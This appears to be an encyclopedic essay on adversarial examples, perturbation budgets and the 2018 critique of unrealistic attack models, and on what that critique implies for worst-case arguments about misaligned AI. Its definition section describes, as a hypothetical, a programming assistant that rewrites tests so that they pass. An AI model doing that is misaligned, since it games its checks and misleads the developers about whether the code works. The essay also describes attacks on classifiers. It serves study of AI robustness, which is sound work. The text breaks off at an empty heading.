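# Whether Critiques of Unrealistic Adversarial Attack Models Undercut Worst-Case Arguments about Misaligned AI

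## What adversarial examples and perturbation budgets are

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model err. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice, which cause an image-recognition program to label them absurdly. Most research on adversarial examples gives the attacker a perturbation budget, which is a limit, usually written ε, on how much they may change a given starting input. From 2018, critics objected that real attackers face no such limit. Their objection may also bear on some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI that reason from the worst case. Those arguments hold that a system is unsafe if it could reach a situation that would make it fail catastrophically, however well it does on average. Judging whether the objection applies to them requires knowing why researchers used the budget.

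### Classifiers and the 2013 discovery

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of these numbers. Training adjusts the classifier's own numbers, called parameters, to reduce a loss function, written L(f(x), y), which is small when the model f gives the input x a high score for its correct label y and large when it does not. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many labelled pictures.

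An attacker can use the same machinery to change the picture. The attacker holds the parameters fixed, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, and nudges the pixels to make the answer worse. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set this up as a search for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the classifier give x + r a chosen wrong label. They could only solve this approximately, but for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a near-identical image that the network got wrong. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled all the altered versions "ostrich", and the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where 1 is the distance from black to white.

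Neural networks make plenty of ordinary mistakes, but Szegedy and colleagues found that small designed changes to an image caused more errors than much larger random noise. When they covered handwritten digits with noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. Designed changes about one-sixteenth that size brought accuracy to zero. Images designed to fool one digit classifier also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair.

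In that first paper an "adversarial example" meant a slightly altered image. The usage has since widened. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture by the researcher who coined the term, defines it by the attacker's intention and drops any requirement that the change be small or that there be a change at all. Goodfellow's own example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". It counts, because Goodfellow went looking for a strange setting that would fool the model. (The attempt need not succeed, either. If it had to, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.)

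### Norms and the standard attack

Setting a budget requires a way to measure the size of a change, usually a mathematical norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three in common use. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels the attacker altered, regardless of how much each one changed. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change every pixel, but only by a limited amount.

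The three norms can give very different sizes for the same change, so a budget that is tight in one norm may permit changes that are large in another. Changing one greyscale pixel from black to white has size 1 in all three. But suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour picture shifts by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The ℓ∞ size of that change is only 0.03, while its ℓ2 size is about 12 and its ℓ0 size is 150,528.

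All the inputs within ε of a starting input x make up its norm ball. The standard attack searches that ball for the change δ that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

This search fixes the size of the change and looks for the highest loss, whereas the 2013 search chose a wrong answer in advance and looked for the smallest change that produced it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used essentially this setup. Under these rules, the attacker receives a starting image drawn at random from the data and may add any perturbation of norm up to ε.

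Attackers usually can't compute the exact maximum for a deep network, so they approximate it. The method that needs the least computation takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every number by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and called this the fast gradient sign method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger version called projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and, after each one, moves any number that has left the ball back to its edge. From 100,000 random starting points around the same image, this search kept reaching nearly the same loss. That is decent evidence that gradient-based searches won't find a much higher loss, though it doesn't rule out an isolated point with a higher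 loss that they all miss.

An allowance of 8/255 per number still sounds too small to matter. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why it is not, using the simplest possible model, a linear scorer. Such a scorer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results; say that a positive total means "panda". Give it 150,528 inputs and let the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, be 0.001. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these changes pushes the total the same way, and together they move it by

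$$\varepsilon \times m \times n = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 4.7$$

where m is the average weight and n the number of inputs. (This ignores pixels already so close to black or white that they cannot move the full distance.) If the score turns into a probability by the usual logistic formula, a picture that started at −2, or a 12% chance of being a panda, ends at 2.7, or 94%.

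Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.001 and a coin flip sets the direction of each change, the total typically moves by about 0.012. A designed change moves it about 390 times as far. That factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect in a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Their one-step attack, with the much larger budget of 0.25, raised the error to 99%.

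Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. The success of the one-step attack on these networks supports that explanation, but the explanation is probably incomplete. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote that the field has struggled to understand fully why these weaknesses exist.

### Why researchers chose a budget

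The budget makes it possible to check the results of attacks without human labellers. To tell whether a model has answered wrongly, you need the right answer. Test images come with labels, but an arbitrary array of pixels does not, and paying people to label every image an attack produces is slow and expensive. If the attacker starts from a picture known to show a panda and may change it only slightly, the result still shows a panda, so the label carries over and a computer can check any number of attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues already described adversarial training this way in 2014, as a procedure in which a rule that copies labels from nearby points replaces the human labeller.

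Four years later, Goodfellow called this setup a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, but has little relevance to practical security. In his view, researchers should make ε as large as they can without changing the correct label, and invisibility was never the aim. Ideally they would test on every possible input, but no one knows how to label them all. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, also say that the norm-bounded attack in the 2014 paper was intended as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that any solution would also work on harder problems.

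The preference for ℓ∞ comes from the same concern about labels. Goodfellow compared distances between handwritten digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair with different labels, a 4 and a 9, was 2.83 apart in ℓ2 distance, but a 4 with harmless random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel was 4.8 from its own original. An ℓ2 budget large enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow a change of digit. In ℓ∞ distance, the noisy 4 was only 0.3 from its original, while the closest pair with different labels was 0.76 apart. An ℓ∞ limit keeps the attacker from making large changes to a few pixels, which could erase or add a stroke.

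Other researchers tied the budget to human perception. Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier suggestions that the norms reasonably approximate human perceptual distance, though they granted that none is perfect. Rando and colleagues describe the norm as a stand-in for visual similarity. If the budget represents what a person would fail to notice, it is a claim about what attackers can change undetected, and researchers can check it against real attacks. On Goodfellow's reading, the budget marks the limit of what an examiner can grade automatically and implies nothing about what any attacker would do.

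Even for scoring models, a perturbation budget is imperfect, because a change within the budget can make the original label wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best model with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and showed people the images that fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that people would score only about 90% on the benchmark and that the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of attacked images, so a model with a perfect score would be matching some incorrect labels.

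No model is near that ceiling yet. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models and lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model as classifying 75.28% of attacked images correctly under the 8/255 budget. That model classifies 93.6% of untouched images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model, so the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a defence that uses randomness, but it used a version of the attack meant for randomised models, so its result is only roughly comparable with the 75.28%.

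### Average error, worst case within a budget, worst case over all inputs

Three different quantities are called error, and they are easy to confuse. The function 𝟙[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over pictures x with labels y drawn from the data.

$$\text{average error: } \ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\big]$$

$$\text{worst case within a budget: } \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}[f(x+\delta)\neq y]\Big]$$

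$$\text{worst case over all inputs: } \ \max_{x}\ \mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y(x)]$$

In the last line, y(x) is the correct label for x, and x ranges over every input that has one. For the most robust model in Bunzel's list, the average error is 6.4% and the error within the budget is 24.7%. Its worst-case error over all inputs is 100%, as it is for any model that makes even one mistake. When all errors count equally, the worst-case error shows only whether a failing input exists, and for realistic models one nearly always does. It becomes informative only when the loss also measures how bad the failure is.

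The middle quantity, which papers report as "robustness", is a kind of average. The search finds the worst point in each ball, and the score then averages over the balls. Gilmer and colleagues call it "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee". If a model scores 99.9%, one starting picture in a thousand still has an error within its ball, and an attacker free to choose the starting picture would choose that one. The score also doesn't measure how the model behaves on inputs outside all the balls.

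The reported number can also differ from the value the formula defines, because the search is approximate and may miss errors, making the model look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. Average error is much easier to measure, since a few hundred or a few thousand random samples give a fair estimate. But random sampling is nearly useless for finding rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

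### Threat models, proxies and misaligned systems

Security researchers describe what they are defending against in a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. In the standard image game, the goal is to get either any wrong label or a particular one. The attacker often has white-box access, which is full knowledge of the model's internals, including its parameters and gradients. The attacker is permitted to add a change within the budget to a picture that someone else picked. A search's attack set is everything it is allowed or able to use, which here is a single norm ball. In an unrestricted attack, the set is every possible input, and the attacker doesn't have to start from a natural one. What a search is allowed to use can differ from what it is able to use, because the norm ball is a rule that researchers wrote, whereas a limit on computing time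 or information would bind even an attacker who ignored every rule.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. The score for "panda" is a proxy for whether the picture contains a panda. A learned reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate another model's output, is a proxy for whether that output is good. The norm budget is also a proxy, for whether the label still fits the image after the attack. It failed on the attacked images that Bartoldson's volunteers could no longer match to their labels.

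Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people or programs optimise for it. Gilmer and colleagues regard adversarial examples as one instance of this. Among ordinary photographs, a high panda score and an actual panda nearly always go together. But a search that optimises only the score isn't limited to ordinary photographs, so it can settle on any input that scores high without containing a panda. Similarly, a hard enough search against a reward model may raise the predicted rating while the real quality falls.

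A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues something other than what its developers intended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats misalignment as a separate problem from misuse, where a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose. An image classifier that labels a bus an ostrich makes an error, but it is not misaligned in this sense because it does not pursue anything. A programming assistant would be misaligned if its developers wanted it to repair faulty code and it instead tried to make the tests pass, rewriting them where that was easier. In an attack on the classifier, an outside attacker uses the model's gradient to search for failures within a perturbation budget. The programming assistant does the searching itself, with the tests as the proxy and the actions it can take as the attack set.

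## The 2018 critique that real attackers are not limited to small changes

Under the standard rules, an attacker is given a picture and may make only a small change to it. Most papers on defences had presented these rules as a matter of security. In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attack that fits them. They could not find a product or service for which the rules made sense, and they concluded that defence papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern".

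The 2018 critique contains several complaints, which do not all have the same implications when the attacker is a misaligned AI system rather than a vandal or a spammer. Some amount to the claim that the rules make attackers too weak. Others are that attackers have easier options than searching for odd inputs, or that ordinary mistakes deserve more attention than those attackers cause deliberately.

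### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues call an attack set an "action space". They describe five, starting with the most restricted.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
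| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned person past both face recognition and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the boxing example, the viewers cooperate with the pirate. They will put up with a cropped picture, a thick border or a recording of a television screen to watch the stolen broadcast. Someone who uploads intimate pictures of another person to harass them can similarly change the rest of the image as long as the victim stays recognisable.

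A spammer has no starting image to alter. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real piece of image spam that its maker composed from scratch to get past a filter, so measuring its distance from an original would be meaningless. They admit that some of their examples are weaker. For instance, a television advertisement might hide a command to a voice assistant, but the command only needs to sound innocent if somebody is listening and the assistant doesn't announce what it is about to do.

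They had no example for the first row. Subtlety does help attackers, because it gives them deniability and an unnoticed attack keeps working for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different picture. The standard rules make subtlety a requirement, although attackers only prefer it.

The order of play matters as well. If the attacker settles on a method before the defender builds a model, the defender can collect samples of what the method produces and train on them. Under the standard rules the defender goes first. The attacker then studies the finished model and designs inputs against it, so the defence has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. Spam filtering is a repeated game in which both sides keep adapting, and a defender there can do useful work by stopping this year's tricks. (Gilmer and colleagues also warn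 against assuming an attacker who knows everything, a complaint that other critics took much further.)

### What a norm fails to measure

Even if an attacker did need to go unnoticed, a norm would be a poor way to state the limit on the attacker's changes. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel, which a person would barely notice but which is a large change in every norm.

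Shifting an image of black lettering on a white page flips pixels along the edges of the letters from black to white or back, so the ℓ∞ size of the change is 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. If 1,000 pixels flip in all three colours, the ℓ2 size is √3,000, or about 55. The largest ℓ2 change that the 8/255 budget allows in a picture 224 pixels on a side is about 12. In an ordinary photograph, few pixels exactly match their neighbours, so a shift changes most of them and the ℓ0 size is large too.

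Raising ε until the ball includes the shifted image doesn't help, because the ball then also includes images that anyone could tell apart from the original. Whether people notice a change also depends partly on how long they look and whether they have reason to be suspicious, and no function of the pixels can capture either factor.

The obvious replacement is to let the attacker make any change that preserves content. One reader pointed out, in a note on the site foldl.me, that this requires knowing which changes don't affect a person's judgement, and that working this out may be as hard as building a model that sees as people do. Gilmer and colleagues more or less concede the point. Some of the best available measures of similarity between images are themselves deep networks, which are what the measure is supposed to test. As a stopgap, they suggest writing down several families of harmless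 changes, training on some of them and testing on the rest.

They prefer this to searching for the worst case, partly because worst-case scores have been so unreliable. Finding the true maximum inside a norm ball is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every instance. Some papers reported that their models did better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, which can't be right, because the stronger attacker could copy the weaker one.

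### Knocking over the stop sign

The most common example in defence papers is an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a stop sign that somebody has knocked over. Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning, works from every angle and in any light, and already happens. Covering the sign with a bag would work just as well.

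The 2018 critique also has a point that designers have to make a self-driving car safe when its classifier is wrong, whatever the cause. Wind blows signs down, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Sometimes the best protection is outside the classifier, such as having a voice assistant notify its owner when it receives a command.

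Other popular examples are no more convincing. A driver could in principle make a licence plate that a traffic camera misreads, but the misreading would only ensure that a human looks at the photograph. A clear spray that makes the plate glare in photographs defeats both the camera and the human. Patterned glasses may fool a face-recognition checkpoint, but a good mask also fools the guard standing beside it. A cheque that a cash machine reads as a larger sum still has to get past a bank teller. Malware writers control the whole program and already encrypt parts of it, so they have no reason to limit themselves to small edits of a randomly chosen sample.

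These arguments are about effort, since an attacker takes the easiest route to its goal. The same reasoning would apply to a misaligned system, which would have little use for inputs that exploit a quirk in a classifier if it could get what it wanted by ordinary means. But none of the examples shows that the target is safer, because in each the real attacker has an easier task than the imagined one.

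### Waiting for an ordinary mistake

The easiest attack is to submit ordinary, unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed made some errors on ordinary pictures, so all of them are vulnerable to it.

If the error rate is r and the pictures are independent, the attacker needs 1/r attempts on average. That is about 16 pictures for the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list, which has a 6.4% error rate, and 200 for the best undefended model. The defended model is therefore more than ten times easier for this attacker to fool. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defences raised the error rate on ordinary inputs.

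People carry out this attack for fun. Not Hotdog is a phone app that judges whether a picture contains a hot dog, and its users posted on Twitter about fooling it with a granola bar, a traffic cone, and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. They presumably had no special expertise and no access to the app's internals. Slightly more effort can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about the critique, cites another paper in which keeping the worst of ten random shifts and rotations cut accuracy by 26% on handwritten digits and 72% on CIFAR-10. The post advises planning first for "an army of internet trolls" and only later for a sophisticated adversary.

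A low error rate stops trolls but may not stop a stronger attacker. Gilmer and other co-authors had earlier studied an artificial dataset on which an attacker could reliably find a network's errors even when the network failed on fewer than one ordinary input in 100 million. Someone using the test set attack would have needed over 100 million attempts on average. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, for many problems, any error at all means that adversarial examples exist for a sufficiently powerful attacker. The earlier study established the exact relationship only for the artificial data, not for photographs. This part of the critique comes closest to a worst-case argument about AI, and it supports such arguments because it implies that a good average record is weak evidence about what a strong search would find.

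### The test on handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had defended against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, and by mid-2018 none had succeeded. Gilmer and colleagues instead let the attacker make any change that kept the digit recognisable. This was a simple version of the harassment case, in which the attacker has to preserve the victim's face but can change the background.

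One attack altered only the background. A pixel counted as part of the digit if it lay within a total of two horizontal and vertical steps of any pixel brighter than 0.7, and the attack could set all the others freely. The classifier got 0% of the resulting images right. The changes were so large by any norm that a ball big enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits. Researchers therefore can't extend the defence to cover this attack by raising ε.

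Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It did not use the model's parameters, design or training data, and it took a median of 6 tries to cause an error.

The authors call the first result unsurprising, because the defence was never meant to do more and others had already beaten it with changes that were small in different norms. The evidence comes from one classifier on an easy dataset, but it shows that a model can withstand every known attack inside its budget and still fail every time against a simple attack outside it.

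Research on small changes can still be useful. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), which Gilmer co-wrote, gives evidence that errors under small designed changes and errors on randomly corrupted images come from the same underlying phenomenon. If so, making models more robust to small designed changes should also make them more robust to random corruption, which is a more realistic problem. Researchers can track that progress by testing models on noisy images, without running an attack.

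### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with the others about what makes a model easy to attack. They wrote that a classifier that makes mistakes over a larger volume of the input space should intuitively only be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied in a separate subsection that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases.

His counterexample is the one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. For each starting picture and limit on the size of the change, it produces exactly one altered picture. That picture is a single point with no volume in the space of possible pictures, so random sampling would essentially never land on it. Yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it, and the attacker needs only one gradient to find it.

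Goodfellow argued that when nobody is attacking a model, the most important factor is how often it meets inputs it gets wrong. An attack makes other factors matter: how easy the errors are to find, whether the same errors work on many models, and whether they keep working. He returned to the problem of repeated errors in *A Research Agenda* (2019). An attacker who finds one input that a fixed model gets wrong can submit it a thousand times, and the model will get it wrong every time. Goodfellow recommended research into models that change each time they run, though he did not offer his own simple example as a real-world security measure.

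This dissent matters more to arguments about misaligned AI than the passage it answers does. Goodfellow's example shows that catastrophic inputs can be a concern even if they make up a vanishingly small fraction of all inputs, because some procedure may lead straight to them.

He did not think that designers should always assume an attacker, either. He called that unrealistically pessimistic in most cases, and assuming that there is never one unrealistically optimistic. The choice should depend on how often attackers turn up. Suppose that a defence costs c points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacked ones, and that a share p of inputs come from attackers. The defence is worth having when pg is greater than (1 − p)c, which is to say when

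$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

In a comparison taken from an earlier paper that Goodfellow co-wrote, one defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice. Bunzel's CIFAR-10 figures imply a similar threshold of 7.3% if the undefended model gets nothing right under attack. In that case, the defence lowers accuracy by 5.9 points when there is no attack and raises it by about 75.3 points when there is one.

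This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that they often aren't. Losing an important email to the spam folder, for example, is worse than letting an advertisement through. If an error under attack is a thousand times as bad as an ordinary one, the threshold drops from 7.3% to about 0.008%. In worst-case arguments about AI, the supposed failures are at least that much worse than ordinary errors. By Goodfellow's reasoning, even a small chance that something is searching for such failures could justify a defence with serious drawbacks, if the defence works against that kind of search.

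### What the authors left out

Gilmer and colleagues criticise papers that claim to improve security while restricting the attacker in ways that no real attacker would accept. They exempt older research on spam, malware and network intrusion, as well as work on small changes that has some other purpose, such as improving how models generalise or imitating biology.

The 2018 critique also exempts the much broader literature that frames learning as a minimax game, in which the designer looks for the model whose worst outcome is least bad. This exemption matters more here because worst-case arguments about AI use similar reasoning. The critique objects to one choice of attack set and offers no argument against worst-case reasoning in general.

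One of their recommendations does pose a problem for arguments about AI, though. They want security researchers to name at least one real system and, ideally, to start from attacks that people carry out. They accept that researchers should also think ahead about hypothetical threats, but want them to favor real ones. An argument about a future superintelligent system would have had trouble meeting that standard in 2018, whatever budget it assumed.

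The 2018 critique also describes adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, which lends some support to worst-case arguments about misaligned AI. It extends the problem beyond neural networks, since attackers can also fool hand-written programs, and camouflage and disguises fool people. If the problem comes from optimising against an imperfect measure, it should appear wherever something optimises hard enough, even if the optimiser isn't a person with a motive.

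### How alignment readers received it

Alignment researchers noticed the paper within months. In October, Shah (2018) included it in the highlights of *Alignment Newsletter #28*, with a summary by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks called it his favourite paper of the year because it countered the "doom" over adversarial examples proclaimed in media coverage and research labs' publicity. He did not mention misaligned AI in the summary.

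He also suggested a case missing from the paper. People might want to alter their own photographs so that Facebook's software can't detect their faces, but the pictures still look the same. This is probably the best candidate for a real use of imperceptible changes, though many users would presumably accept a slightly worse picture in return for privacy.

Hendrycks, perhaps the 2018 paper's warmest admirer, took the narrowness of the standard rules as a reason to study stronger attackers, not as evidence that adversarial robustness has no bearing on dangerous AI. In a later issue of the Alignment Newsletter, he commented on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper he co-wrote, and said that systems encoding proxies must become more robust to optimisers, which means more adversarially robust. In a 2022 post with Thomas Woodside, he wrote that future threat models would be broader than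 the adversarial ones of the time.

On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* summarises the paper and asks why people did so much work for such dubious gains. It suggests they did so because the problem fits in one short equation, needs no specialist knowledge, and gives funny results that make human vision look good. The post draws no conclusion about AI risk.

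Catherine Olsson's *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) offers a more sympathetic explanation, treating small-change examples as a proof of concept. If a system is safe only so long as its classifier never makes an obvious mistake, these examples show that the system is unsafe, even if no attacker would ever use them. In a LessWrong post about the essay, Olsson added that people who work on agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents, run into similar confusion when they try to justify their research. Nicholas Carlini makes a similar argument in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Making a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole threatens nobody, Carlini says, but the fact that it is possible points to something fundamental about machine learning models. Such a proof of concept can refute a guarantee, but it can't show how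 often the failure would occur or whether anything would seek it out.

Nobody appears to have cited the 2018 paper to argue that worst-case arguments about misaligned AI fail. The nearest case is John_Maxwell (2019), *The Goodhart Game*, a LessWrong post that opens with the paper's abstract and calls adversarial examples overrated. John_Maxwell disputes the analogy between adversarial examples and Goodhart's law. On this view, an AI system that runs into Goodhart's law picks an input itself to maximise something and may happen to pick one it has misjudged, whereas an adversary deliberately picks inputs that the system handles badly. The two cases then have little in common beyond the fact that models make mistakes.

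John_Maxwell supports this with a calculation. If two models make independent errors and are right 99% and 99.9% of the time, the weaker one is wrong in about ten of every eleven disagreements. Anyone with the better model can therefore find the weaker one's errors by searching for disagreements. Preventing every such attack would require 100% accuracy. A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that this proves too much. If a detector mistakes close-ups of the sun for cats, Gurkenglas argued, those pictures shouldn't count as adversarial examples, because they are far from any likely starting image. John_Maxwell answered that they do count under a broad definition like Goodfellow's.

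John_Maxwell did not mean this criticism to dismiss AI risk, and proposed a benchmark closer to the alignment problem. In it, a program receives imperfect data about a function representing what its operator wants. The program either proposes the input it estimates to be best or abstains, and its score depends on how far its choice falls short of the function's true maximum. The usual adversarial set-up is an odd special case of this benchmark, in which the program has two options and an enemy has chosen both.

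The argument that there is no adversary has a weakness, however, because even without an enemy, a program that optimises an estimate tends to settle on an input that the estimate overrates, as with the panda score. In *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, the research group FAR.AI also gives adversarial weakness far more importance than John_Maxwell does, arguing that a wide variety of current alignment proposals will fail if advanced systems remain exploitable.

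A similar complaint appeared in 2025, without reference to the 2018 paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with methods like today's would kill everyone. Their evidence included the alien behaviour of current models under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that this shows little about future systems, since there is no reason to expect their environments to select inputs adversarially. Because this objection is about whether inputs would be adversarially selected at all, it is not answered by pointing out that a misaligned system is not limited to small changes.

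## The opposite complaint that researchers give attackers too much power

The 2018 critique objected mostly to rules that hold the attacker back. Many people who defend real systems complain instead that researchers give the attacker too much power. The attacker in a typical paper may change each pixel only slightly, but has white-box access, computes gradients, queries the model without limit and pays nothing for any of it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that real attackers rely mostly on guesswork and simple tricks. Its authors, who came from two universities, Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence, named the 2018 critique as the closest earlier effort to their own.

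They recall a forecast from the consultancy Gartner that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use adversarial examples, stolen models or poisoned training data. In August 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. "Evasion" gave two results and "adversarial machine learning" gave six. This measure is crude because it covers only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, but the result is far below 30%.

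### Three cases from practice

The first of Apruzzese and colleagues' three case studies is Facebook's defence against spam. In most research papers, one classifier examines a spammer's picture and the spammer sees the verdict at once. At Facebook, that classifier is the last of four layers, so knowing its gradient would solve only part of the spammer's problem. The earlier layers check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and behaviour unlike an ordinary user's. The automation check also stops attackers from sending test queries in rapid succession. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get a different response next time.

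The second case concerns phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, a commercial detector built from several image classifiers marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the authors went through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. Phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 of these pages, blurred its logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the name on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-reading software for decades.

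The authors admit they can't be certain how the pages came about, because only the attackers could confirm it. The sample was also limited to pages the detector was unsure about, so a page that fooled the detector completely would not have come up for review. The study is therefore better evidence that simple tricks work than that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

The last case is a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure how much effort an attack takes, and by that standard the winners' attack took the least. But the winners were two people with expert knowledge of web pages, and they finished on day 42, the last day. The third-placed contestant worked alone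 and finished on day 12. The team that sent 9,982 queries had apparently automated them and probably put in little human effort.

An appendix also describes a 2020 malware competition in which the winning attackers simply hid each malicious program inside another program. All their samples got past every detector, including the winner of the defence prize. Attackers may succeed easily even without the powers that researchers assume they have.

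### Adding costs to the threat model

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on a real system, and 27% never mentioned costs. The team's complaint is about what the papers leave out when taken together. They don't call any of the papers wrong, and they think it appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge.

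They want every threat model to include the costs to both sides. A system's designer first compares what an attacker would gain from an attack with what it would cost, which gives a rough idea of how likely the attack is. The designer then combines that likelihood with the damage to get the risk, and decides whether the risk justifies the cost of a countermeasure.

The proposal uses only broad categories such as "high" and "low", but a simple version can be written in symbols. Say that an attack succeeds with probability s, brings the attacker B if it does, and costs C to attempt. An attacker who cares only about profit goes ahead when

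$$sB > C$$

If the defender expects n such attempts, each doing damage D when it succeeds, a countermeasure that would stop them all is worth its price K when

$$n\,s\,D > K$$

The attacker's benefit (B) and the victim's damage (D) can differ widely. For example, a ransomware victim who refuses to pay gives the attacker nothing but still has to repair the damage.

Spam is an example of this reasoning. A single post earns a spammer almost nothing, so spammers have to post in bulk. That requires automation, and automated accounts don't behave like ordinary users. A spammer who patiently imitated a real person could get past the behavioural checks but would rarely earn enough to justify the effort, so Facebook can tolerate missing a few such spammers.

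Defenders can rely on this only where they can tolerate a few successful attacks. If D is enormous, the countermeasure may be worthwhile even when n is far below one, just as Goodfellow's threshold implied for errors that are much worse under attack. Apruzzese and colleagues partly allow for this. They write that government-backed attackers don't have unlimited resources either, but that companies would want to study an attack by one if it could be devastating.

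Practitioners had already been making the economic argument. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote in a 2022 Twitter discussion that the expensive part of a cybercrime is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no recognisable signature, not finding an adversarial example. Battista Biggio, a researcher who had helped develop such attacks, replied that his group wanted to show that some designs were much less secure than others, and never meant to defeat a complete commercial product.

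### What access outsiders have

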